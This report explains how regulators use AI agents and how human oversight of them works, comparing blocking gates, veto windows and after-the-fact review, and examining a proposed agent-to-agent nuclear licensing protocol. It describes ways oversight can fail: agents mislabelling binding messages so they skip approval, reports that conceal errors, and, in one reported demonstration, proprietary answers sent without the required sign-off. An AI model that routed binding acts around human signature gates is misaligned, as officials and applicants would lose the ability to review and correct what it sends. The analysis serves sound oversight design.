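# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Regulatory Decisions and Human-on-the-Loop Gating

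## How is AI used in regulatory decisions, and what messages make up a case?

Public authorities decide whether a reactor may run, a drug may be sold or an invention can be patented. Such a regulatory decision concerns a particular person or firm, and it may be a licence, a formal demand for information, a refusal or a penalty. Officials have begun to use AI in this work, mostly to search records and prepare drafts. Researchers have proposed also letting the AI systems of regulators and applicants exchange messages. Human oversight is how officials watch, correct and answer for what those systems produce. In one form of oversight, human-on-the-loop gating, a person supervises all the messages, but only certain kinds wait for that person's approval. Which kinds should wait depends on what each message does in a case.

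### One application, from filing to decision

A firm that wants to build a small reactor in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors. The application can run to thousands of pages and contains design data that competitors would like to see, so the firm asks the agency to keep parts of it confidential. The NRC acknowledges receipt and checks whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, staff open a docket, the official record of the case, and begin the review. An executive order of May 2025 limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months.

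Suppose a reviewer reading the chapter on cooling finds a valve whose failure rate has no source. She can phone the firm's engineers with an informal question and get an informal answer. There is no deadline for replying, and what either side says is not normally binding. But if the safety finding will depend on the failure rate, that number has to go on the docket, so the reviewer writes a formal information request, which the NRC calls a Request for Additional Information (RAI). The request sets a deadline, and a firm that ignores it puts its application at risk. The firm sends a formal response and vouches for its accuracy. When staff have no more questions, they write an evaluation that sets out what they checked and why they find the design safe or unsafe. The agency then grants or refuses the licence.

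The middle steps of this sequence can repeat for years. NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, received about 4,000 RAIs and spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour to get its design certified, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). Some of that cost came from design changes during the review, including new valves for the emergency cooling system, which made staff re-examine parts they had already reviewed.

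A message class is a kind of message defined by what it does in a case. Leaving aside public hearings and outside parties, the reactor application has eight. Details vary between agencies, but the usual effects are these:

| Message class | Sender | Deadline | Secrets | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Applicant | None until the regulator accepts it | Design data, trade secrets | Applicant answers for its accuracy |
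| Acknowledgment | Regulator | None for a bare receipt; acceptance for review can start the timetable | Rarely any | None for a bare receipt; acceptance opens the review |
| Informal question | Regulator | None | May reveal a reviewer's unfinished thinking | None |
| Informal answer | Applicant | None | May reveal design data | Usually none |
| Formal information request | Regulator | Starts the applicant's time to reply | May repeat confidential data | Applicant must answer |
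| Formal response | Applicant | Meets the applicant's deadline | Often holds design data | Commits the applicant to its contents |
| Evaluation | Regulator | None by itself | May need cuts before publication | Gives the reasons; changes no rights by itself |
| Grant or refusal | Regulator | Can start the time for a challenge | Rarely any | Settles what the applicant may do |

A binding act changes someone's legal position. For the regulator, this covers accepting an application for review, issuing a formal information request, and granting or refusing the licence. Non-binding messages can still reveal secrets. Dave and colleagues describe a case as two private stores of knowledge, the applicant's and the regulator's, and one shared docket that both sides can add to but neither can delete from. The regulator also has information to protect, such as its internal deliberations before a decision.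 A rule that holds only binding acts for approval would let through an informal answer that reveals a fuel design, and no official could take the disclosure back.

The wording of a message also doesn't reliably indicate its class. In October 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began a pilot in which an AI tool searches for earlier publications that might defeat a patent claim. The office sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten of them before examination begins. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) explains that this notice is not an official action under the patent statute and needs no reply. If an examiner cited the same documents in a formal rejection, an applicant who ignored it would eventually lose the application.

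### Agents, and three uses of AI

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and sending messages, without instruction at each step. In December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices in the United States, offered agents to all its staff. The FDA described them as pursuing goals by "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions". Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a query and stops, an agent checking a chapter might find the relevant regulation, fetch the test report that the chapter cites, compare the two and write up the mismatch. If it fetches the wrong report, every later step will be based on that mistake.

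The oldest and most common use of AI in regulatory work is searching and summarising documents. Only the official reads the output, and the typical harm is that the search misses a document or the summary misstates one. The second use is drafting text for an official, which may end up in a formal request or an evaluation, but only after someone adopts it. The third use is exchanging messages with another organisation's agent, where an error can reach the other side, and perhaps the docket, before any person has seen it. An agent can serve all three uses, so knowing that a system is an agent is little help in judging its risk. An agent that sorts files inside an agency may need less oversight than a simple chatbot that drafts refusals.

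### What regulators have deployed

Official US pages from autumn 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 led agencies to adopt it in place of "artificial intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that both terms refer to the same technologies.

NRC's *How We Are Using SI*, the 6 November 2026 version of the agency's public inventory of its generative AI, has four entries. Two are deployed: SimplifAI, an internal chatbot for retrieving and generating text, and Microsoft's Copilot assistants for routine office tasks. The pre-deployment entries are a shared platform called USAi, which gives access to several companies' models, and a test of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini. The January version, NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, states that AI is no substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation. The November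 version has the same sentence with a stray "S" in place of "AI".

The four entries in the NRC's AI inventory understate how much the agency uses AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in March 2026 that staff had "rolled them up" from many uses, most of them still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). With SimplifAI, an employee types a query on an internal website, and an OpenAI model answers from NRC documents instead of the open web.

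It is harder to establish how close the NRC's tools come to a licensing decision. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists reviews of licence renewals, inspection preparation and first drafts of documents among the agency's uses, but doesn't separate uses already in progress from those under development. NRC slides on activities for 2026 add the item "Pilot AI Agents" and a use in acceptance reviews, which determine whether an application enters review.

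The FDA has gone further, at least in the number of people using the tools. It launched Elsa, a language model for staff, in June 2025. In May 2026, version 4.0 added custom agents and document generation, and the agency began connecting Elsa to a new platform that merges more than 40 sources of application data, so reviewers don't have to load files by hand. According to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, the health secretary testified in spring 2026 that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI. The FDA says that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is a lot to verify for such a widely used tool, and the agency's announcement gives no figures for how long the checking takes or how many errors it finds.

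It is also unclear who is now responsible for keeping that promise. The commissioner and the chief AI officer who introduced Elsa have both left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, said the leadership and governance of the agency-wide work were uncertain, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. In November the FDA (2026) still described its AI systems as tools to help employees.

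At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the trademark side has adopted AI fastest. Class ACT, an agent released in March 2026, sorts new trademark applications into classes of goods and services and adds the codes that make logos and odd spellings searchable. The office says this used to take five months and now takes minutes. USPTO's *Head of the class* puts the total at 250,000 applications. It also reports that all trademark staff, including examining attorneys, have had access since 1 July to Scout, a general language model, for summaries, research and drafting.

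Accounts differ on when people check Class ACT's output. IPWatchdog reports that examining attorneys review it before it takes effect. The USPTO also says that people review it, but adds that attorneys and the public benefit "almost instantly", which suggests that the codes go live first and are corrected later. This may be tolerable for search codes, because a wrong code doesn't cause a trademark to be refused, though it could hide a conflicting mark from someone who searches before it is corrected. Letting a refusal take effect before anyone reviews it would be much harder to defend.

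### Trials and proposals

The use of AI in patent examination is still at the trial stage. At a public webinar on 29 April 2026, officials said that patent examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, though supervisors had been testing a tool since the previous summer. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) describes the plan for the following year, which is to run narrow pilots on tasks such as outlining what a claim covers and matching each claim to earlier documents, and to expand only if quality improves. Examiners are to remain the authors of record and final decision-makers, and every AI suggestion must be traceable to its sources.

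The search pilot for applicants attracted little interest. By mid-April the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, for a programme with 3,200 places, and it extended the deadline to 1 June. One attorney told IPWatchdog that seven of the ten documents listed in his notice were irrelevant and the other three barely relevant. One complaint doesn't show how well the tool works, but it shows why the legal class of the notice matters. Because the notice requires no answer, an applicant can ignore a bad list.

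The Energy Department tested AI on the applicant's side of licensing. With Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories, it used an AI tool called Gordian to write one chapter of an NRC licence application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. The tool follows step-by-step instructions from experts to retrieve passages from source documents and write text that cites them. It produced 208 pages in about a day, and the department estimates that a team would need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert reviewer compared the result to a "Revision 0 document", a first draft for others to correct.

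Some of the gaps in the chapter came from the preliminary documents the team supplied, and others came from the tool. The tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range, a distinction that can determine what a licence allows an operator to do. The praise comes from the department that ran the trial, and no regulator had to rule on the chapter. The next phase would use approved safety documents from willing participants, and the department wants a separate tool for tracking discrepancies. The department expects experts to spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

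Two further steps are still proposals. The first is for patent examiners to use AI agents, which Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 could shorten review to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). He presumably means more informal questions and fewer formal rounds. The second, more radical step is for agents to exchange messages directly. Dave and colleagues have built a working pilot of a protocol for this in nuclear licensing, with human approval for the decisions that matter most for safety. They note that none of the federal deployments they surveyed extends beyond a single organisation. None of the newer official accounts describes an agency's agent corresponding with an applicant's. The patent search notice comes closest because it sends AI output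 outside the agency, but the recipient is a person and is not asked to do anything.

### More messages than officials can read

Much of the pressure to automate comes from backlogs. The patent office had 838,000 applications waiting in January 2025. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, warns that the effort to reduce this backlog puts the quality of examination at risk. Hiring is also slow, with the NRC taking an average of 148 days to fill a post in fiscal 2023.

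AI speeds up writing far more than it speeds up careful reading. Gordian wrote 208 pages in a day. At three minutes a page, which is fast for a safety analysis, one person would need more than ten hours to read them, without checking any citations. Spending one minute on each of Class ACT's 250,000 applications would take over 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of one employee's time. If applicants and regulators both have such tools, a firm could answer overnight a formal request that once took weeks, but the reviewer would read no faster than before and might already have the next reply waiting.

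Agencies and their officials remain legally responsible for decisions made with AI. Federal policy requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with serious legal or safety effects, and the patent office insists that its examiners must still author what they sign. An agency issues a refusal in its own name, and officials have to defend the reasons, including any that an AI system drafted and nobody had time to read.

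## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. The two arrangements therefore differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the responsible official is ill for a week and nobody covers for her, an agency with a human in the loop sends out no decisions that week, while an agency with a human on the loop sends out every decision the system makes.

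### One request under five release rules

An agency can release a message in more than two ways. Suppose an agent now does the first reading for the reviewer who found a valve failure rate with no source. The agent finds the gap and drafts a formal information request that gives the applicant 30 days to supply the source. The draft is wrong, because the source is in an appendix that the agent didn't open. It enters the reviewer's queue at 9 a.m. on Monday, but she is busy and won't look at the queue until Wednesday.

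Under a blocking gate, the request waits until a named person approves it. On Wednesday the reviewer reads the draft, finds the source in the appendix and rejects the request, and the applicant never hears of it. A correct request would also have waited two days, and that delay matters in a review with an 18-month limit.

A veto window gives her a set time, here 24 hours, to stop the request. The system alerts her at 9 a.m. on Monday. She hasn't objected by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, so the request goes out. By the time she looks at her queue, the applicant's 30 days have started.

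Under notice with a right to undo, the system acts without waiting. It sends the request on Monday and tells the reviewer at once, and she withdraws it on Wednesday. The applicant no longer has to answer, but its engineers may have already spent two days on the question, and the reviewer can't take back any confidential data the request quoted.

With after-the-fact review, the request goes out on Monday and nobody gets an alert. At the end of the month an inspector checks a tenth of the messages sent, so there is a nine-in-ten chance of missing this one. Even if the inspector does check it, the applicant has probably done the work already. The review is more useful for later cases, since an inspector who finds several such requests can work out that the agent skips appendices.

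Without review, the agency learns of the mistake only if the applicant complains, and many applicants would rather answer a needless question than argue with the authority that will decide their licence.

Only the blocking gate puts a human in the loop, and a veto window puts one on the loop. Under the other three rules, the agent sends the message before anyone can stop it, although a reviewer who gets an immediate notice can halt the agent before it sends another.

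### Where the terms come from

The idea of a range came from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. At level 5 of their ten-level scale, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time, so silence allows the action instead of preventing it. At level 7 the computer acts and must then report, at level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

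Critics objected that the levels didn't guide designers, though Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to. Later researchers refined the scale by separating four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits regulators because an agent might search documents unsupervised but still need approval to send a request.

The debate over weapons produced the best-known definitions of the loop terms. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, divides robotic weapons by how much people take part. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select targets and use force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without any human input. The report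 counts this last group as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter. It cites a related warning from Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, that an override is ineffective if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

The Pentagon divides weapons differently. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. Autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised" ones, which a person can stop. The 2012 directive also grouped them this way, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that this did not match Human Rights Watch's own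 separate categories. The Pentagon therefore always counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, whereas Human Rights Watch calls it fully autonomous only when the supervision is a formality. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, says that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy.

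The directive also lets an operator select targets in advance as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count. A similar distinction applies when an official at a regulator approves messages in bulk. If she approves 15 drafts listed on her screen, she has selected particular messages. But approving "all requests for a missing source", including ones that no agent has drafted yet, authorises a type of message, and no human is in the loop when the agent sends one.

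A third set of terms comes from the 2019 AI ethics guidelines written by an expert group that advised the European Commission. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the group's definition of human in the loop: "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group considered this impossible or undesirable in many cases. Human on the loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and can monitor its operation. The third term, human in command, means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. An agency head who forbids agents to draft refusals is in command in this sense, even if she never reads a message.

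A capability to intervene is weaker than a requirement to approve. If the reviewer can stop any message within 24 hours, the European definition puts her in the loop, while Human Rights Watch's puts her on it. Applied to messages, the definitions sort the five release rules roughly like this:

| Release rule | Sheridan and Verplank | Human Rights Watch | U.S. Department of Defense | EU expert group |
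|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking gate | Level 5 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Veto window | Level 6 | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | In the loop, if every message has a window |
| Notice with a right to undo | Level 7 | Out of the loop | Autonomous | On the loop |
| After-the-fact review | Closest to level 8 | Out of the loop | Autonomous | On the loop |
| No review | Level 10 | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Neither in nor on the loop |

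Usage has since become looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who takes part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. It traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person prevents accidents, in weapons the person authorises force, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model. Someone who labelled training data last year could be "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense without seeing the valve request.

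A draft European standard, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is meant to supply common terms for human oversight. For now, when an agency says it keeps a human in the loop, it is hard to know what that means unless the agency also explains what happens to a message that nobody opens.

### When does a veto window protect anyone?

A veto window protects the applicant only if the reviewer notices the message, understands what is wrong with it and acts before the time runs out. The chance that she stops a faulty message is the product of three probabilities:

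P(stop) = P(notice) × P(understand, once noticed) × P(act in time, once understood)

Suppose, for illustration, that the values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.34. Out of 100 faulty messages, the reviewer notices 60, sees the fault in 42 and stops about 34. The other 66 go out, even though she succeeds more often than she fails at each step. Even if a longer window raised the last value to 1, she would stop only 42. To stop 90, she would need to succeed about 97% of the time at each step.

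Averages can also hide days when the reviewer stops few faulty messages. Suppose the office is quiet on half of all days, when each value is 0.9, and busy on the other half, when the values fall to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The averages across all days are still 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. But the reviewer stops 73% of faulty messages on quiet days and about 10% on busy days, when an agent is likely to send the most messages.

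There are good reasons to expect low values for noticing and understanding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose "situation awareness" when they move from doing a task to watching a machine do it, meaning that they perceive and understand less of what is happening. Agents make this worse because they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and their reports can conceal failures. In the valve case, the alert would show a well-written request that correctly described the gap in the chapter, with no hint that the agent had skipped an appendix. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on overseeing agents comes from software development, so it can't supply values for a licensing office. But the concern is an old one in process control. Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation may add to the problems of operators who remain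 responsible for abnormal conditions.

The Pentagon's directive has design requirements that correspond closely to the three probabilities. Weapon interfaces must give transparent feedback on the system's status, which helps operators notice a problem. They must also be readily understandable to trained operators and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For operator-supervised weapons, the operator must also be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A veto window for messages needs a similar timing test, because twenty-four hours may be enough for a two-line question but far too short for a request that cites 200 pages of analysis.

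With a blocking gate, two of the three probabilities no longer affect safety. A message that the reviewer doesn't notice, or doesn't reach in time, stays in the queue. A faulty message gets out only if she reads it, misses the fault and approves it. If she still recognises 70% of faults, at most 30 of the 100 faulty messages go out, compared with 66 under the veto window. However, every sound message also has to wait for her approval.

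That comparison assumes that she reads as carefully when she has to approve everything, but she probably won't. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, could lower the 70% further. An agency that requires approval for every message may end up with both a backlog and the rubber stamp that Thurnher warned about.

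### Gating a few messages in a supervised flow

Human-on-the-loop gating is meant to make steps wait for approval where it matters, without requiring the reviewer to approve everything. The name is confusing because some authors call a step "human on the loop" even though it blocks until someone approves.

The US defence company Anduril has advertised its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this puts a human in the loop. The drone could apparently complete the mission alone, but the operating rules prevent it. So a system's technical capacity doesn't determine which kind of oversight it has. The same agent software could run with a blocking gate at one agency and with no review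 at another.

In nuclear licensing, Dave and colleagues also use "human on the loop" for a protocol in which some messages wait for a person. The term describes the flow as a whole, which a person supervises continuously, even though chosen classes of message have a blocking gate. Suppose a regulator's agent produces 185 bare acknowledgments and informal questions in a week, along with 15 formal information requests. If the reviewer does nothing, the 185 go out and the 15 wait, so she is in the loop for the formal requests while staying on the loop for the whole flow.

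Supervising the flow of messages is a separate job from approving the 15 formal requests. An agent might send 40 informal questions about the same valve, each of them reasonable, and overwhelm the applicant's engineers without triggering a gate. To catch this, the supervisor needs to see how many messages the agent sends and on what subjects. She also needs the power to pause the exchange, or to put informal questions behind a gate until someone fixes the agent. If she spends the whole week on the 15 formal requests, no human is effectively on the loop for the other 185 messages.

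The agency must also decide how to treat a supervisor's silence when the connection fails. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications. A message system could similarly hold all messages when alerts stop reaching the supervisor, since silence can reasonably count as approval only if the supervisor has had the chance to object.

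### How agent designs sort actions

Designers of general-purpose agents make a similar division. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a pattern called the Approval Gate. Deny rules first block dangerous actions, allow rules then approve low-risk ones automatically, and everything else goes to a person. The designer sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the idea through five permission levels, which range from asking before any dangerous action to having no gates.

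In a regulator's system, a deny rule could stop any message to one applicant that contains another's trade secrets, and an allow rule could release simple acknowledgments. A formal information request would match neither rule, so it would wait for the reviewer. Any kind of message the designers hadn't foreseen would also wait, which is an advantage of sending unmatched messages to a person instead of releasing them.

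A deny rule blocks an action permanently, while a blocking gate only holds a message until someone approves it. The pattern's three sets of rules don't include notification, in which the agent acts and immediately tells a person. An agency could add a notify rule for messages that it can withdraw with little consequence, such as an informal question that contains nothing confidential. The agent would then have four possible instructions: send, send and notify, wait for approval, or never send.

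All of this depends on the software sorting messages correctly. If it mistakes a formal request for an informal question, an allow rule releases it without the reviewer seeing it. Huang and Zhou say accurate sorting is critical, and they warn that very fine categories become a burden to maintain. They have tested whether their scheme can describe systems in fields such as lending and healthcare triage, but those tests don't measure whether the gates catch errors.

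They also recognise that actions that are safe one at a time can do damage together, and recommend hard limits, such as caps on how often an agent can use a service. A cap of five informal questions per applicant per day would have stopped the agent with 40 questions about one valve on its first morning, even if the supervisor was looking at something else.

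## How would a message protocol hold binding acts for a human signature?

In the Regulatory Context Protocol (RCP), which Dave and colleagues designed for nuclear licensing, the sending agent must give every message a type from a fixed list. A task that ends in a binding act stops until a named person signs. Other tasks finish without approval.

The protocol is a research project funded by the US Energy Department, not an NRC system. *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization* (Grabaskas, 2026) lists it among the department's licensing projects as a way to link industry's agents with the NRC's. *Modernizing nuclear licensing to expedite advanced reactor deployment*, from Argonne, the national laboratory where Dave works, describes a "digital express lane" that might help reviewers in the future.

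RCP adapts Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents from different organisations find each other and exchange messages. An agent can reach its own organisation's databases and tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol or any other interface the organisation prefers.

### Four requirements

Dave and colleagues derive four requirements from a model with two private stores of knowledge and one shared docket. Information sovereignty means that each side alone decides what leaves its private store. The NRC's agent can't search the applicant's files and learns only what the applicant's agent puts in a message. They concede that an agent may still carelessly disclose too much in a message. Verifiable shared state means that every message between the two organisations, including informal ones, enters a single log that neither side can edit.

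An invented fact becomes permanent once it is signed, so epistemic grounding requires every binding entry an agent writes to trace back through a chain of citations to a regulation, a controlled engineering document or an earlier signed entry. If the agent can't supply that chain, a person has to write the entry.

The human oversight requirement calls for human-on-the-loop gating. Officials can watch the log in real time and intervene in any task, and the software must block each binding act until a named person signs it cryptographically. The signature shows who approved exactly which text.

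### Seven message types and one log

Before two agents exchange anything, each reads the other's "agent card". The card identifies the agent's organisation, the dockets it may act on and the address for matters that need a person. An agent may have permission to read a docket, to write to it or to start a new task. The agents then communicate in seven main types of message, which correspond to the classes in the reactor case like this:

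| RCP message type | Sender | Message class |
|---|---|---|
| information-request | Regulator | Informal question |
| information-response | Applicant | Informal answer |
| document-submission | Applicant | Submission |
| document-acknowledgment | Regulator | Acknowledgment |
| rai-notification | Regulator | Formal information request (notice of issue) |
| rai-content | Regulator | Formal information request (the questions) |
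| rai-response | Applicant | Formal response |

Each message also has fields for the regulation and the technical subject, so software can route it without interpreting the prose. An official can hold every rai-content message with a one-line rule, but the rule works only if the sending agent picks the right type. If an agent labels "submit your validation reports by Friday" as an information-request, the software can check that the fields are complete but not that the label fits the words.

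None of the seven message types covers a safety evaluation or granting or refusing a licence. Dave and colleagues present the seven only as the primary types, and they do want a signature before the NRC releases an evaluation, but a gate that works by message type can't hold an evaluation until someone defines a type for it. The acknowledgment is also ambiguous, because they describe it as a receipt but define no separate type for accepting an application for review, a step that can start the timetable.

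A neutral host stores the log, called the Context Stream. Every entry has a hash, a short code computed from the content that would no longer match if anyone changed a character. Every message also has one of four confidentiality labels: public, proprietary, or one of two labels for security-related information. The log for a case uses the NRC's docket number. In this design, the log and the docket are the same thing, which has legal consequences for informal answers.

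### Where a task stops

A task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the NRC's agent asks the applicant's agent an informal question, the task waits in "input-required" until the answer arrives, then returns to "working" and eventually moves to "completed", and none of these steps needs a person's approval.

Suppose instead that the agent reviewing the cooling chapter decides the missing source for the valve failure rate calls for a formal request. The task moves to "auth-required", and the agent sends the reviewer a summary of what it proposes to do. Her signature lets the task complete. If she rejects the request, the task ends as "failed", with her reason on record.

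Each agent tracks its own tasks. The host doesn't manage task states, but it is supposed to enforce the signature rules on messages between the organisations. So if an agent's software fails to stop for a signature, the host can still refuse an unsigned formal request, provided the agent labelled the request as formal.

### Two demonstrations

Dave and colleagues tested the protocol on a mock application for PRO-AID, software that detects faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium. One set of agents played the NRC and another played the applicant.

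In the first demonstration, the NRC agent asked for the settings of the statistical test that PRO-AID uses to detect changes in sensor readings. The applicant's agent gave a 1% probability of a false alarm, a 1% probability of missing a real fault and a moving window of 100 readings, or about 1.7 minutes at one reading a second. The NRC agent then asked how quickly the software would detect realistic damage and whether anyone had tested the settings on simulated faults. The applicant's agent answered that detection would take about five minutes for a gradually clogging filter and two for a failing pump, and reported 10,000 simulated runs with 0.8% false alarms and 0.6% missed faults. The two rounds took under two minutes in total, and no person approved any of the four messages.

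In its first answer, the applicant also promised fewer than one false alarm a day. But a 1% false-alarm rate in each of the day's 864 separate 100-second windows would produce about nine. The promise could still be right if the 1% applies to a longer period, but the applicant didn't specify one and the NRC agent didn't ask. The apparent discrepancy matters little in itself because the numbers come from a mock application. A human engineer might have missed it too, but the exchange didn't require one to check.

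The second demonstration began in the same way, with a question about how the applicant had verified and validated its software. The applicant's agent said it had compared the models with data from an experimental reactor and a test loop, but that formal documents were under revision. When asked for the test results, it said the formal reports were incomplete and the preliminary results had not had an independent quality review. The NRC agent then drafted a formal request for the software specifications, validation reports and an uncertainty analysis, noting that two informal requests had failed to produce adequate documents. The task then stopped for an NRC reviewer to confirm the technical case and the legal basis.

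The demonstration ends there because a formal response requires people to do engineering work. The paper argues that the gate makes a formal request "a deliberate, costly act", so agents have a reason to try the informal route first. That seems right, and the record of failed attempts gives the reviewer something useful to judge.

But the second demonstration also raises a doubt about the first, in which the applicant's agent described the detection settings as validated. Both statements may be true, since they concern different parts of the software, but a reviewer who saw them together would probably want to reopen the first question. Because nobody is assigned to approve informal answers, anyone who sees both statements together will do so by chance.

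### What the NRC already asks people to approve and sign

Under NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), a formal information request currently starts with the technical reviewer, who drafts a safety evaluation with "holes" where information is missing, then writes requests to fill them. The reviewer's branch chief approves the requests, a project manager edits them, and a licensing branch chief approves them again. Agency lawyers review some of them. Division managers must also agree to a second round of questions from the same branch on the same subject.

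The project manager then sends a draft to the applicant, offers a call to clarify it, and normally issues the final version within five business days. The applicant usually has 30 days to respond. If it misses the deadline, the NRC may deny the application.

NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), codified at 10 CFR 50.9, requires any information an applicant provides to the agency, not only formal filings, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An applicant that identifies information with significant implications for public safety must also notify the NRC within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers the information.

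According to NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* (2001), a docketed submission about a licence application also needs an oath if staff will use it to prepare a safety evaluation. This includes supplements and responses to formal requests. The signer, whom senior management must have authorised in writing, can use a notary or declare under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. The stated purpose is to "heighten the signer's awareness of the legal obligation to tell the truth". The guidance covers only paper filings, so the NRC would have to decide whether a cryptographic signature in RCP counts as making the declaration.

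A third rule, 10 CFR 2.390 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*), protects trade secrets. A company that wants the NRC to keep material confidential must file an affidavit. An officer or upper-level manager whom the company has assigned to review the material must sign it and explain what harm disclosure would do. The Commission can waive the affidavit.

These rules may change before anyone deploys the protocol. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes amending the parts of the regulations that contain these rules, though not necessarily the rules themselves. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for 26 February 2027.

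### Is one gate enough?

Dave and colleagues give three examples of binding acts that require a signature: issuing a formal request, submitting a docketed application and releasing a safety evaluation. But in explaining the benefits of message types, they suggest that an agency could meet the oversight requirement by gating "rai-content alone". That would leave the applicant's submissions and the NRC's evaluations without a gate.

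The signature requirement might not even protect the formal request. The protocol splits the request into a notification and a set of questions, and according to the paper, the notification starts the response period. If only the questions wait for a signature, an agent could start the applicant's deadline before any official has approved them.

The best reply is in the specification, which sends any task that would create a binding commitment through "auth-required", whatever its message type. On that reading, the example that gates only rai-content is careless and does not reflect the design. An agency that follows the specification would hold the notification and the questions together and release both with one signature.

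Drafts need similar care because, under the NRC instruction, the 30 days in new reactor reviews start when the agency issues the draft, not the final version. The protocol is supposed to distinguish drafts from signed entries, but the illustration of the second demonstration shows the formal request entering the shared log before the human checkpoint, while the paper's sequence diagram puts approval before the agent issues the request. If the applicant can read an unsigned draft in the shared log, the applicant and the NRC could disagree about whether the 30 days have started. The safest arrangement is to keep the draft inside the NRC until someone signs it.

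The short confirmatory request is another binding message that could bypass the approval gate. The NRC uses it to get a simple fact onto the docket, for example by asking an applicant to confirm a maximum operating temperature that staff saw in its records. Dave and colleagues say such requests "map[] cleanly" onto their informal exchange, which has no approval step. But the NRC's instruction classifies them as a type of formal information request, subject to the same guidance unless otherwise stated. Putting them in the informal channel would remove the branch chiefs' approval from a message that the applicant has to answer. If the applicant replies with more than a yes or no, the NRC treats the exchange as an ordinary formal request.

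### Answers that nobody signs

The gap between the specification and the demonstrations is wider on the applicant's side. In the specification, an agent preparing to submit proprietary design data must pause until the responsible officer signs the justification for keeping it confidential. In the second demonstration, the applicant's agent sent two answers marked proprietary, and the published exchange shows no pause or signature.

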